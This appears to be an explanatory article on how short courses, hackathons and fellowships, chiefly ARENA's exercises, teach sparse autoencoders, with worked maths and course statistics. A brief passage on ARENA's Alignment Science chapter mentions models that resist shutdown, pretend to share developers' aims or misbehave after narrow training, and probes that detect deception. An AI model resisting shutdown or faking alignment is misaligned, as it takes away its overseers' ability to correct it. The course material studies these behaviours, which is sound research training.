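# How short courses, hackathons and part-time programs taught sparse autoencoders to newcomers

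## Sparse autoencoders and the programs that teach them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The two papers that brought it to wide notice appeared in autumn 2023. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies that use it on language.

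From 2024 on, many newcomers to AI safety learned about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) outside university courses. Some worked through the programming exercises in the ARENA course. Others joined weekend hackathons run by Apart Research, a nonprofit, or part-time team projects at AI Safety Camp and SPAR. A smaller group did SAE research full time as fellows of LASR Labs or MATS. The difficulty of the method largely determines how far a person can get in a weekend or in three months of part-time work, and its core is small enough to work through on paper.

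### Superposition

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, which has a few hundred entries in a very small model and thousands in a large one. Most entries don't stand for a single property of the text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

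The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A feature is a property of the data that the model may represent, such as "this text is in French", and the explanation assumes that the model represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can fit grows exponentially with n.

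In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is absent from 80% of the inputs, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

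Overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at 0.31 on each neighbour. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, can filter out such small false signals with the help of a slight negative offset, provided that few features are present at once. With five independent features, each absent nine times in ten, two or more coincide on only about 8% of inputs. The pentagon works better because errors on those inputs add less to the network's total error than leaving out three features altogether would.

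Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is uncertain how much of this carries over to real language models. But the case for SAEs does not depend entirely on the hypothesis. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue that a faithful, sparse and readable breakdown of activations would be useful even if the model computed some things in another way.

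### Encoder, decoder and loss

If a model stores features as overlapping directions, someone interpreting the model has to find which few directions add up to a given activation vector. There are far more candidate directions than numbers in the vector, so the problem generally has no unique answer. It is tractable only because the answer should be sparse, meaning that almost every candidate contributes nothing.

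An SAE approximates that answer in two steps. Its encoder computes, for every latent, a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. A latent is one unit of the SAE, with its own learned direction, and the encoder's output for it is either zero (inactive) or a positive number (its activation). The decoder then multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results, plus a fixed bias vector. With x for the model's activation vector, f for the list of latent activations and x̂ for the reconstruction:

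f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f is usually much longer than x. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons.

Training runs this over millions or billions of activation vectors and adjusts the weights to bring down a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The SAE's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty, which is a coefficient λ times the sum of the latent activations. A larger λ yields fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Training uses no labels and doesn't specify in advance which features the SAE should learn.

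Researchers would ideally penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, which leaves gradient-based training no gradient to follow. They penalise the sum of activations instead and use the count afterwards as a measurement called L0, the average number of latents active on one input. The decoder's directions must have length one, because otherwise training could double a direction's length, halve its activation, and get the same reconstruction for half the penalty.

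### One activation worked by hand

In a simple example, the model has two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). λ is 0.4 and the decoder bias is zero. The activation vector to reconstruct is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the third direction, so the SAE could reconstruct it from the third latent alone or from the other two together.

| Latents in use | Activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
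|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, exact reconstruction | 2.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Third, lowest loss | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| First and second, exact reconstruction | 1.2 and 1.6 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| First and second, lowest loss | 1.0 and 1.4 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

Using the third latent alone incurs a smaller penalty because it reaches the target with 2 units of activation, while the two axis latents need 2.8 in total. Adding a little of the other two doesn't lower the loss either. With the third latent at 1.8, the leftover error is (0.12, 0.16). Activating the first latent would initially reduce squared error by 0.24 per unit of activation, and activating the second would reduce it by 0.32, but either would add 0.4 per unit to the penalty. Both therefore stay at zero, and L0 on this input is 1. The same tradeoff shapes the directions that latents learn during training. If vectors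 along (0.6, 0.8) occur often enough in the data, a latent that points that way lowers the overall loss.

The table also shows a defect that researchers call shrinkage. The best activation is 1.8, although the true strength is 2.0, because lowering the activation by 0.2 reduces the penalty by 0.08 and adds only 0.04 of error. In this example, every active latent's activation is λ/2 too low. The same rule explains an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in which an SAE with a single feature and a coefficient of 1 returns 1/2 instead of the correct value of 1.

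Measurements also show shrinkage. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a direct test that froze the choice of active latents and re-optimised only their strengths. In an SAE with the L1 penalty, the strengths rose by nearly a quarter on average, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap. In a TopK SAE, which doesn't use that penalty, the average strength did not change.

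TopK keeps the K largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. In the worked example, an encoder that measures the vector along each direction gets 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. With K = 1, only the third latent stays active, at 2.0, and the reconstruction is exact. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and leaves activations above it unchanged, so thresholds of 1.8 would give the same result here. Both fixes add settings that can be chosen badly. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on synthetic data with 128 known features, where TopK recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 and 23.4% at K = 50.

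### Latents, features and dead latents

Early papers used the word "feature" both for what the model represents and for what the SAE has learned. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned and "feature" for a concept the model is thought to represent. Newcomers can easily confuse the two, because they see latents when they open an SAE but hope to find features. Features are also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively used "feature" to mean a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

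One latent that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail shows how loosely a latent can match a property. It fires mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. The Arabic share rises from 25% among its weakest activations to 98% among those above 5. In a random sample, the latent also missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different latent for Arabic script was active instead. An inactive latent therefore doesn't prove that the property is absent. This problem is more systematic in feature absorption, where a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over its role.

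Other latents stop activating on any input. These dead latents take up room in the SAE while contributing nothing. To fix this, Bricken and colleagues used resampling. They checked at intervals for latents that had not fired over many training steps, and reset those latents' encoder weights to match data points that the SAE reconstructed badly.

### From small models to Claude 3 Sonnet

Sparse autoencoders draw on sparse dictionary learning, which neuroscientists used in the 1990s to study vision. Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge then proposed sparse autoencoders, in an interim report, as a way to take features out of superposition.

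Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues followed up that report in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and took their vectors from the residual stream, the channel through which each layer passes its results to the next. To test whether the latents meant anything, they had GPT-4 describe each one from text on which it fired. A second model then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The latents scored higher than directions found by standard statistical methods, clearly in early layers but barely in the last. Of the first five latents in one layer, the best scored 0.57, the one for "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and one scored below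 zero. The SAE also failed to capture everything in the activations. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Training programs were involved from the start. Hoagy Cunningham listed MATS as an affiliation on the paper, and the program is credited in the acknowledgements with greatly helping him.

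Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Towards Monosemanticity* a few weeks later. Bricken and colleagues used a smaller model, a one-layer transformer, and a much larger training set of 8 billion activation vectors. They focused on one SAE with 4,096 latents and published an interface where anyone could browse them.

It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in images, and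 more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The share of dead latents rose with size, from about 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left some 12 million of its 34 million latents live.

### What brought the method within a beginner's reach

Nobody could repeat the Claude experiment at home, since the model is proprietary and the computation enormous, but experiments on small models were feasible. Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, and a run finished in under an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card that anyone can rent. Elhage and colleagues had already published a notebook that reproduces their toy network in a web browser.

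Then laboratories began to release free trained SAEs for larger models. The biggest early release was Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published in August 2024 for its open Gemma 2 models. It contains more than 400 SAEs, each trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues estimated that producing it took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of storage for activations. They said they released the SAEs because, unlike older interpretability methods, SAEs were expensive enough to limit what researchers outside industry could attempt. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and adds tools for the chat-tuned versions.

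Three open tools handled most of the remaining programming. TransformerLens is a library for reading and editing a model's activations while it runs. SAELens, which works closely with it, trains SAEs and loads pretrained ones; the example in its documentation fetches a Gemma Scope SAE in a few lines of code. Neuronpedia is a website for browsing latents, showing the text on which each one fires and proposed explanations of its meaning. It began as a game in which volunteers explained neurons, and according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, it collected over 10,000 explanations before dropping the game in early 2024. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes the site's subsequent move to SAEs, starting with those for GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model. Visitors can also try steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations along a chosen direction. According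 to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, all this requires "no setup and no GPU".

In an afternoon, a beginner can type a sentence, see which latents fire, guess what one of them represents, and test the guess with a sentence meant to break it. Few research methods in machine learning give results so quickly. However, a label based only on the examples that activate a latent most strongly is easy to produce, and Lamsiyah and colleagues class it as weak evidence. Better evidence comes from testing the label on unseen text, including near misses on which the latent should not fire. A separate, ongoing dispute is whether SAEs do better than simpler methods on practical tasks.

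### The formats

Newcomers learned about SAEs in settings that differed in length, in how much help was available and in what was expected of participants at the end. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a full-time programming course that ends with a week-long capstone project, which participants choose themselves. ARENA also publishes its exercises free online, so anyone can do the SAE part without attending. Sprints are research hackathons that last a few days, and Apart Research runs the best known ones in AI safety.

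In a part-time program, such as AI Safety Camp or SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research), a team works some hours a week for about three months under a project lead or mentor. Full-time fellowships, such as LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) and MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), are more selective, fund their fellows and have them work under an experienced researcher for several months.

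All of these programs cover much more than SAEs, so a program's total number of participants or papers doesn't measure how many people learned the method or how much work they did with it.

| Format | Length | Hours | Selection | Supervision | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA exercises online | Own pace | Learner's choice | None | None, but solutions are available | Completed exercises |
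| ARENA course | Four to five weeks | Full time | By application | Teaching staff | Exercises and a capstone |
| Sprint | A few days, usually a weekend | Participant's choice | Open sign-up | Light: talks and some advice | Short written report |
| Part-time program | About three months | Some hours a week | By application to a project | Project lead or mentor | Team research project with a write-up |
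| Full-time fellowship | Several months | Full time | Competitive | Experienced researcher | Research paper or similar |

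## What a learner does in ARENA's sparse autoencoder exercises

Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA and works on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote the course's SAE exercises in late 2023. They are notebooks that combine explanation with code that runs in a web browser. For each exercise, McDougall names a function and describes its inputs and expected outputs, but leaves the code blank. The learner writes the code, runs a test that McDougall supplies and, when stuck, opens a second notebook with the solutions. The first version, *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* (McDougall, 2023), has seven sets of exercises. Five cover superposition, one covers SAEs in toy models, and the last covers an SAE trained on a language model.

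A learner needs Python and enough linear algebra to explain what a matrix product does. The harder requirement is practice with multidimensional arrays, such as one indexed by text, token and entry of the activation vector. Kaieda (2026) worked through the material alone and kept a log, *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, on the blog of the Japanese company Classmethod. Most of Kaieda's difficulties came from losing track of how a line of code had rearranged an array's dimensions, and few from the mathematics.

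### Five features in two dimensions

The learner begins by rebuilding the small network with which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition. It squeezes five features into two numbers and then tries to get the five back:

h = W x

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Here x lists the strengths of the five features, h is the pair of numbers in the middle, and each of the five columns of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The learner generates data in which each feature is usually absent and has a random strength when present. The network is trained to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. The learner can plot the columns of W as arrows and watch the pentagon appear as the features become sparser.

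The learner can also vary each feature's importance, the weight that the loss gives to errors on that feature. McDougall told a reader that when features become too dense for the network to store all of them, it usually drops the less important ones first. He suggested that the equivalent in a language model would be how much a feature improves the model's predictions when it is present. In the SAE exercises, he left importance equal for all features, which makes the exercises easier and their setup somewhat less like a real model.

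Another set of exercises makes some features tend to occur together and others exclude each other. Exclusion is the usual case in language, since any one passage contains only a few of the things a text could contain. It suits superposition because features that never occur together can't interfere. A further set moves the ReLU onto the middle layer, so that single neurons can carry meaning and the toy model resembles an MLP layer, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. A learner who is short of time can skip most of this. Kaieda concentrated on the first section and the SAE section, and *Small models*, part of the anonymous, unofficial study guide arena-in-12-weeks, assigns the same two.

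In the SAE section, the learner freezes the trained toy network, collects many of its two-number vectors h, and trains an SAE on them without giving it x. In the simplest case, the SAE has five latents. The learner can check whether their directions end up on the five corners of the pentagon by comparing them with the true directions, which are the columns of W.

Reconstruction error alone wouldn't answer the question. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct any pair of numbers exactly, but a learner would find out nothing about the pentagon from them. The sparsity penalty counts against them because it favours a single latent that points at a feature, as in the example worked by hand earlier. If the coefficient λ is too low, the penalty hardly matters and training can settle on these four latents. Kaieda evidently ran into something similar, since a later article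 announced in the log is about an SAE with a reconstruction loss of 0.0000 and unreadable latents.

### Resampling dead latents

Even with a sensible λ, some of the five latents often die during training, meaning they output zero on every input. Ordinary training can't revive them because it adjusts each weight according to how a small change would affect the loss, and small changes to a dead latent's weights have no effect on it.

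Suppose that four latents align with four corners of the pentagon and the fifth latent is dead. Let the L1 coefficient λ be 0.2 and the decoder bias zero. Each live latent has encoder weights of length 1.3 along its own direction and a bias of −0.4. When its feature is present at strength 1, it outputs 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9, which is below 1 because of the L1 penalty, and the squared error is 0.01. When only a neighbouring feature is present, it outputs 1.3 × 0.31 − 0.4, which is practically zero, as it should be. But this means that no latent responds to the fifth feature, so when only that feature is present, the SAE returns almost nothing and the squared error is about 1.

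The crudest remedy is to give the dead latent a new random direction and hope. In two dimensions that has a fair chance of working. In a language model, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything in the data. The procedure that Anthropic published in 2023 therefore aims the latent at something the SAE currently gets wrong:

1. Find the latents that have not fired on any input over a recent stretch of training.
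2. Run the SAE on a batch of activation vectors and record its error on each.
3. For each dead latent, draw one vector from the batch at random, with a probability proportional to the square of the error.
4. Set the latent's decoder direction to that vector, scaled to length one.
5. Set its encoder weights to the same direction, at one fifth of the average length among live latents, and set its bias to zero.
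6. Clear what the optimiser, the routine that updates the weights, has stored about the old ones.

In the example, an input with the missing feature has 100 times the error of an input with one of the other four, so squaring makes it 10,000 times as likely to be drawn. The dead latent is now almost certain to receive the right direction. Drawing at random also helps when several latents are dead, because always choosing the worst vector would give them all the same direction.

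The small encoder weights keep the revived latent from disturbing the reconstructions that already work very much. One fifth of 1.3 is 0.26, so the latent at first outputs only 0.26 when its feature appears at full strength, and 0.08 when a neighbour appears. But it is active again, so training can change it. At 0.26, increasing the activation reduces the squared error at a rate of 1.48 per unit and raises the penalty by only 0.2 per unit, so the latent grows quickly.

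The toy section builds up to this step. McDougall trained several SAEs side by side and animated the result, with resampled latents in red. All of the SAEs ended up with the five features. He had reworked the resampling code by 20 December 2023, when he announced corrections to the first version. By the end of the toy section, the learner has seen an SAE fail, repaired it, and compared the result with a known answer.

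### Opening a trained SAE

In a language model there is no such answer to compare with. In *SAEs on real models*, arena-in-12-weeks introduces this part of ARENA by explaining that the learner now has only the model's activations and behaviour, and that an SAE just gives people a list of latents to test. The guide also says that ARENA distinguishes strictly between features and latents here.

The learner writes little code at first. They use SAELens to load GPT-2 Small and an SAE that someone else trained on its residual stream. One more command runs text through both and stores the results. In the study guide's example, the text is "The Golden Gate Bridge", and the last line of code lists the index numbers of the five latents that respond most strongly to the final token. The learner then has to look up these numbers to interpret them.

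Neuronpedia's page for a latent is called a dashboard. The guide suggests that before working on the exercises, learners look on the site for one latent that seems to track meaning, one that seems to track grammar or formatting, and one they can't explain. ARENA then has the learner write the code behind a dashboard, piece by piece.

To find the latent's top activating texts, the learner first runs a large sample of text through the model, records the latent's activation on every token, sorts the results, and prints the highest ones with the words around them. This is mostly bookkeeping, but the array dimensions that troubled Kaieda become awkward here because the code has to convert a position in a long list back to a particular word in a particular text.

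A histogram shows how often and how strongly the latent is active. It helps the learner avoid judging a latent by its top texts alone, which would have been misleading for the Arabic-script latent described earlier.

The last main piece is the latent's effect on output tokens. At the end of its computation, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a vector for that token. A latent with direction d and activation f adds f × d to the stream. If nothing later interfered, it would therefore raise the score of a token with vector u by

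f × (d · u)

The learner takes the dot product of the latent's decoder vector with each token's unembedding vector, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values. These are the tokens the latent most promotes and suppresses. The calculation covers only the latent's direct effect on the output. A latent in an early layer may affect the output mainly through later layers, so its list can look like noise even when the latent matters.

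In McDougall's example from the first version, one latent fires on an opening bracket after code typical of Django, a framework for building websites in Python, and promotes the token "django". The top texts show when the latent fires, and the output effects show which token it promotes. McDougall considered this latent very useful to the model because, although it rarely fires, its prediction is usually right when it fires strongly. He contrasted it with another latent in the same SAE that often promoted a wrong token, and guessed that other latents might be balancing it out. A learner who read only the top texts couldn't have told which of the two latents made better predictions.

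### Which latents matter for a task

After using dashboards to work out what individual latents do, learners start with a model behavior and look for the latents responsible. The exercises use indirect object identification, in which the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The task suits beginners because the right answer is clear and researchers have already identified the attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) that GPT-2 Small uses to find it.

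The learner works with SAEs trained on the output of attention layers. A convenient measure of success on the task is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Because the reconstruction is a sum, that difference splits into one direct contribution per latent, which is the latent's activation times the dot product of its direction with the difference between the two name vectors:

f × d · (u_Mary − u_John)

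A latent with an activation of 4 and a dot product of 0.3 contributes 1.2 towards the right answer, while one with an activation of 10 and a dot product of 0.01 contributes 0.1. Sorting by contribution therefore gives a much better shortlist than sorting by activation, because the most active latents on the sentence aren't necessarily the relevant ones.

These latents are still only candidates, because the formula again covers only direct effects. To test one, the learner can set it to zero, run the rest of the model, and see how far the difference in scores falls. It may fall less than the formula predicts if later layers compensate. Kaieda saw this happen in GPT-2 when removing a whole attention head and planned an article about it.

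Indirect object identification is also a fair task for SAEs, because researchers have found interpretable latents for it both in SAEs trained on general text and in SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind. A learner who finds nothing has therefore probably made a mistake, which is useful to know when practising. In research, finding nothing is seldom such a clear sign of a mistake.

### Connections between latents

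After finding which latents matter, the learner examines how one leads to another by tracing a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. To trace a circuit in terms of latents, the learner places one SAE at an early layer and another at a later layer, then computes gradients between their latents. Each gradient measures how much a later latent would change if an earlier latent's activation rose slightly.

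Computing these gradients is practical only because few latents are active at once. Two SAEs with 24,576 latents each make about 600 million pairs, but if only 60 latents are active in each on a given token, 3,600 pairs remain, and most of those gradients are small. However, the gradient is zero for any later latent that is currently inactive, so it misses cases where a moderate increase in the earlier latent would activate the later one. Each gradient also depends on everything else the model is computing, so it may not hold for a different text.

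MLP layers are the main source of that second problem, because they respond in a nonlinear way to their whole input at once. ARENA therefore introduces transcoders. An SAE on an MLP layer takes the layer's output and reconstructs that same output. A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output, so it can stand in for the layer:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

A transcoder uses the same formulas for f and x̂ as an ordinary SAE and differs only in its reconstruction target, but this change makes circuits much easier to follow. Suppose an earlier transcoder has a latent with direction d, and a later one has a latent with encoder weights e. If we ignore the rescaling that transformers apply between layers, the earlier latent adds f × (d · e) to the later latent's input along the direct path between them. The factor d · e is the same for every text, so if it is 0.5,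 an activation of 3 always adds 1.5. The learner can read such a connection from the weights once and then check whether the model uses it on particular texts.

A transcoder only approximates an MLP, so the circuit omits whatever part of the MLP's output the transcoder fails to predict. A tidy diagram of the connections doesn't show how much is missing.

### Training runs and their metrics

Except in the toy stage, the learner has so far used SAEs that other people trained. The training section uses SAELens to set up new SAEs on four models.

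| Model | Activations that the SAE reconstructs | What the case offers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1L, a one-layer model of simple children's stories | MLP output | A small model with plain, predictable text |
| A two-layer model with attention and no MLPs | Attention output | Latents that trace back to attention heads |
| Gemma-2B, an open Google model | Residual stream | A realistic model that needs a large graphics card |
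| OthelloGPT, trained on moves in the board game Othello | MLP layer | A board position against which to check latents |

The work on OthelloGPT is most like the toy stage, because the moves so far determine the position on the board. The learner can compute the colour of a given square at any point in any game and check whether a latent fires when the square has a certain colour.

During a run, the learner watches charts on Weights & Biases, a service that records training. The reconstruction error should fall, few latents should be dead (never active), and L0, the average number of latents active per input, should settle at a moderate level. The learner uses these charts to judge whether λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, is too large or too small. Beginners adjust λ more than any other setting.

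Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. It compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions: with the original activations, with the reconstruction, and with the activations set to zero.

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

A loss recovered score of 1 means no damage, and 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than deleting the activations. Deletion does so much harm that a high score is often less impressive than it looks. For example, Cunningham and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 in Pythia-70M. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss rose from 3.22 to 3.69. If deleting the activations had raised the loss to 10, loss recovered would have been 93%. Learners who know how the score works can report the increase in loss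 next to it.

None of these numbers measures whether the latents are interpretable, so the learner has to go back to dashboards and test sentences to check, this time with latents that nobody has labelled.

Many learners probably never reach the training exercises, which the study guide lists as optional. It treats the introductory part, with pretrained SAEs and dashboards, as the core of the week. It advises anyone who runs out of memory on free Colab to switch to GPT-2 Small. Kaieda suggests skipping the Gemma parts or renting a graphics card, while the toy models run well on an ordinary processor.

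### Three versions, from 2023 to 2026

McDougall wrote the exercises for ARENA's third course, scheduled for 8 January to 2 February 2024 in London offices shared with MATS fellows. He released them separately before the course began, after Neel Nanda, who supervises research at MATS, and others in its interpretability streams convinced him that people outside ARENA would want them. That first version was mostly about superposition. Only the last of its seven sets dealt with an SAE on a language model, and the free SAEs and tools that later made the subject accessible were only starting to appear.

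ARENA ran its fourth course from 2 September to 4 October 2024, and on 13 October McDougall announced a much larger version of the SAE exercises that he had built around it. He numbered the theoretical material 1.3.1 and the SAE material 1.3.2, and he recommended that most people do only the second, which began with a shortened toy stage. This expansion added the work with SAELens, Neuronpedia, attention SAEs and transcoders, as well as the four training runs. Learners in 2023 had spent most of their time on why SAEs might be needed, but the new version let people skip that part and start with a trained SAE.

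In early 2026 McDougall split the SAE set, which had become very long, and moved the pieces. The 2026 numbers below follow Kaieda's list of August 2026, and arena-in-12-weeks uses the same numbers for the two sets it assigns.

| Material | Late 2023 | October 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition and SAEs in toy models | Sets 1 to 6 | 1.3.1, shortened in 1.3.2 | 1.5.4 |
| Using and training SAEs on language models | Set 7 | 1.3.2 | 1.3.3 |
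| Connections between latents | None | 1.3.2 | 1.4.2 |

Set 1.4.2 now ends with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the model's computation on one prompt. Each node is an active latent, and each edge shows how much one node adds to another. The learner first builds a graph by writing code to compute every edge and prune nodes with little influence. The learner then switches to circuit-tracer, a library that does the same work, and uses it to group related latents and to test the graph by intervening on the model.

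The same expansion added two exercise sets on other ways of reading activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property. Learners replicate a paper by Marks and Tegmark that found true and false statements clearly separated inside language models, then a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research that used probes to detect deception. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations in ordinary words. Learners assemble a working oracle and use it to find out how a fine-tuned model differs from the original.

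McDougall also wrote a new chapter called Alignment Science, with five exercise sets that are each meant to take a day or two. The sets are mostly about how models behave, and none focuses on SAEs. Learners study models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, examine reports of models that resist shutdown or pretend to share their developers' aims, and build an AI agent that interrogates another model. ARENA called this the largest expansion of its material so far and moved everything to a new website, learn.arena.education.

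The additions fit a change of direction in the field. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how his team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models and turned to problems where it could measure progress on current models. McDougall works on that team, which Nanda leads at Google DeepMind. In its plan for the 2026 interpretability week, ARENA also called part of the new content "pragmatic interpretability".

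SAEs still have three of the 12 sets in the interpretability chapter, by Kaieda's list, and three of the 33 in the whole curriculum. But the chapter now has more material for the same five days. Some participants in the June 2026 course got only about halfway through that week's content, according to ARENA. Kaieda also noticed that ARENA's code repository describes everything in the chapter as optional after the first two sets, which cover building a transformer and basic interpretability. The website doesn't mark any set as required or optional. Someone can therefore complete ARENA without training or examining an SAE.

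### Replication and research

ARENA's interpretability week is meant to help participants understand methods for analysing a model's internals and replicate results from key papers. The SAE exercise sets serve that purpose well. A learner who finishes them has written an SAE, revived its dead latents, built a dashboard from raw activations and traced a connection between two layers. They can read an SAE paper and know what most of the numbers mean. They can also tell when a library's output is nonsense, which is harder for someone who has only clicked through Neuronpedia.

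The format limits what else learners can learn, because they never have to decide whether a question is worth a week of their time, or notice that it isn't and drop it. McDougall chose the model, the layer, the task and the measure of success, and a test function can check the learner's code only because he already knows the right output. Even the most open-ended set of 2023, on a link between superposition and the way networks shift from memorising to generalising, consisted of a single exercise, replicating Anthropic's paper on the subject with a good deal of guidance.

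The other gap is comparison with simpler methods. Suppose a learner finds a latent that seems to detect Python error messages. A sceptic would ask whether it does so better than a linear probe trained on a hundred labelled examples, or a search for the word "Error". Answering requires labelled data, a fair way to set each method's threshold, and a criterion for success chosen in advance. McDougall's summaries of the SAE sets list no exercise of this kind. Researchers who evaluated SAEs on indirect object identification made such a comparison, using a second set of directions built from labels, such as which name is the right answer. They found that some SAEs trained on that task could be used to edit the model's behaviour about as well. A beginner who only searches for latents may find a plausible explanation, but can't tell whether the SAE was needed to find it.

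The 2026 version narrows the gap somewhat. Linear probes now have their own exercise set, two places before the one on using SAEs, so a learner can study both SAEs and their most obvious competitor within a few days. McDougall has also added exercises about experiments that go wrong. In one, from the Alignment Science chapter, an attempt at steering fails and the learner has to work out why. This is closer to research than filling in a function, although McDougall still chose the failure.

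AI coding assistants are changing the purpose of the exercises. McDougall used to advise against using them because writing out matrix products by hand helps people understand those products. In 2026 he leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to move through the material quickly and complete only the exercises that seem worth the effort. He argued that the notebooks still offer tested code, a sensible order and an explanation of how each topic fits into the field, and that they encourage a skepticism that coding agents tend to lack. If he is right, learners will depend less than they did in 2024 on being able to write a dashboard from scratch and more on being able to choose a good question and a fair comparison.

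People who attend the course in person get some practice at that in the capstone week, and in June 2026 they also got some in a hackathon. Online learners have to arrange it themselves. Kaieda, for example, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to set up small experiments whenever an exercise left a question unanswered, and planned three articles on the results.

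## Who takes the ARENA course and what its surveys show

ARENA has run its in-person course eight times, the last six after McDougall had written the first SAE exercises. Those six courses had 154 participants in total, so at most 154 people have done the exercises in London with teaching staff at hand. The true number is probably lower, because participants finish the core exercises of the interpretability week and then choose from a large set of others, according to ARENA's call for applicants to the ninth course. ARENA's reports on past courses don't include the number who chose SAEs.

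ARENA numbers its courses like software releases:

| Course | Dates | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | January to February 2024 | No figure | 11 |
| 4.0 | September to October 2024 | About 350 | 33 |
| 5.0 | April to May 2025 | 330 to 350 | 28 |
| 6.0 | September to October 2025 | About 280 | 27 |
| 7.0 | January to February 2026 | About 370 | 29 |
| 8.0 | May to June 2026 | 571 | 26 |

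After the small third course, ARENA tripled the intake and added a fifth week. The number of applications for 5.0 is a range because ARENA gave about 350 in its report on that course and about 330 in its report on 7.0. The figure of 26 for 8.0 excludes one person who started and dropped out. ARENA scheduled a ninth course, with about 30 places, for 5 October to 6 November 2026, so it has no results yet.

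### Who gets in

Applicants fill out a form, take a coding test and then have an online interview. The test, which ARENA calls "Leetcode-style", consists of short programming puzzles like those in software job interviews. ARENA looks for people who program well and are likely to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. It advertises mainly where readers already know the field, such as the job board of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. ARENA covers travel, housing and meals but pays no stipend, so participants have to be able to go without income for a month or more.

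Getting into ARENA has become much harder. ARENA made offers to 31 of about 280 applicants for 6.0 (11%) and to 35 of 571 for 8.0 (6%). Its report on 8.0 also gives the number of offers as 30 in one place, but only 35 fits the rest of the account, since eight people couldn't come and 27 started.

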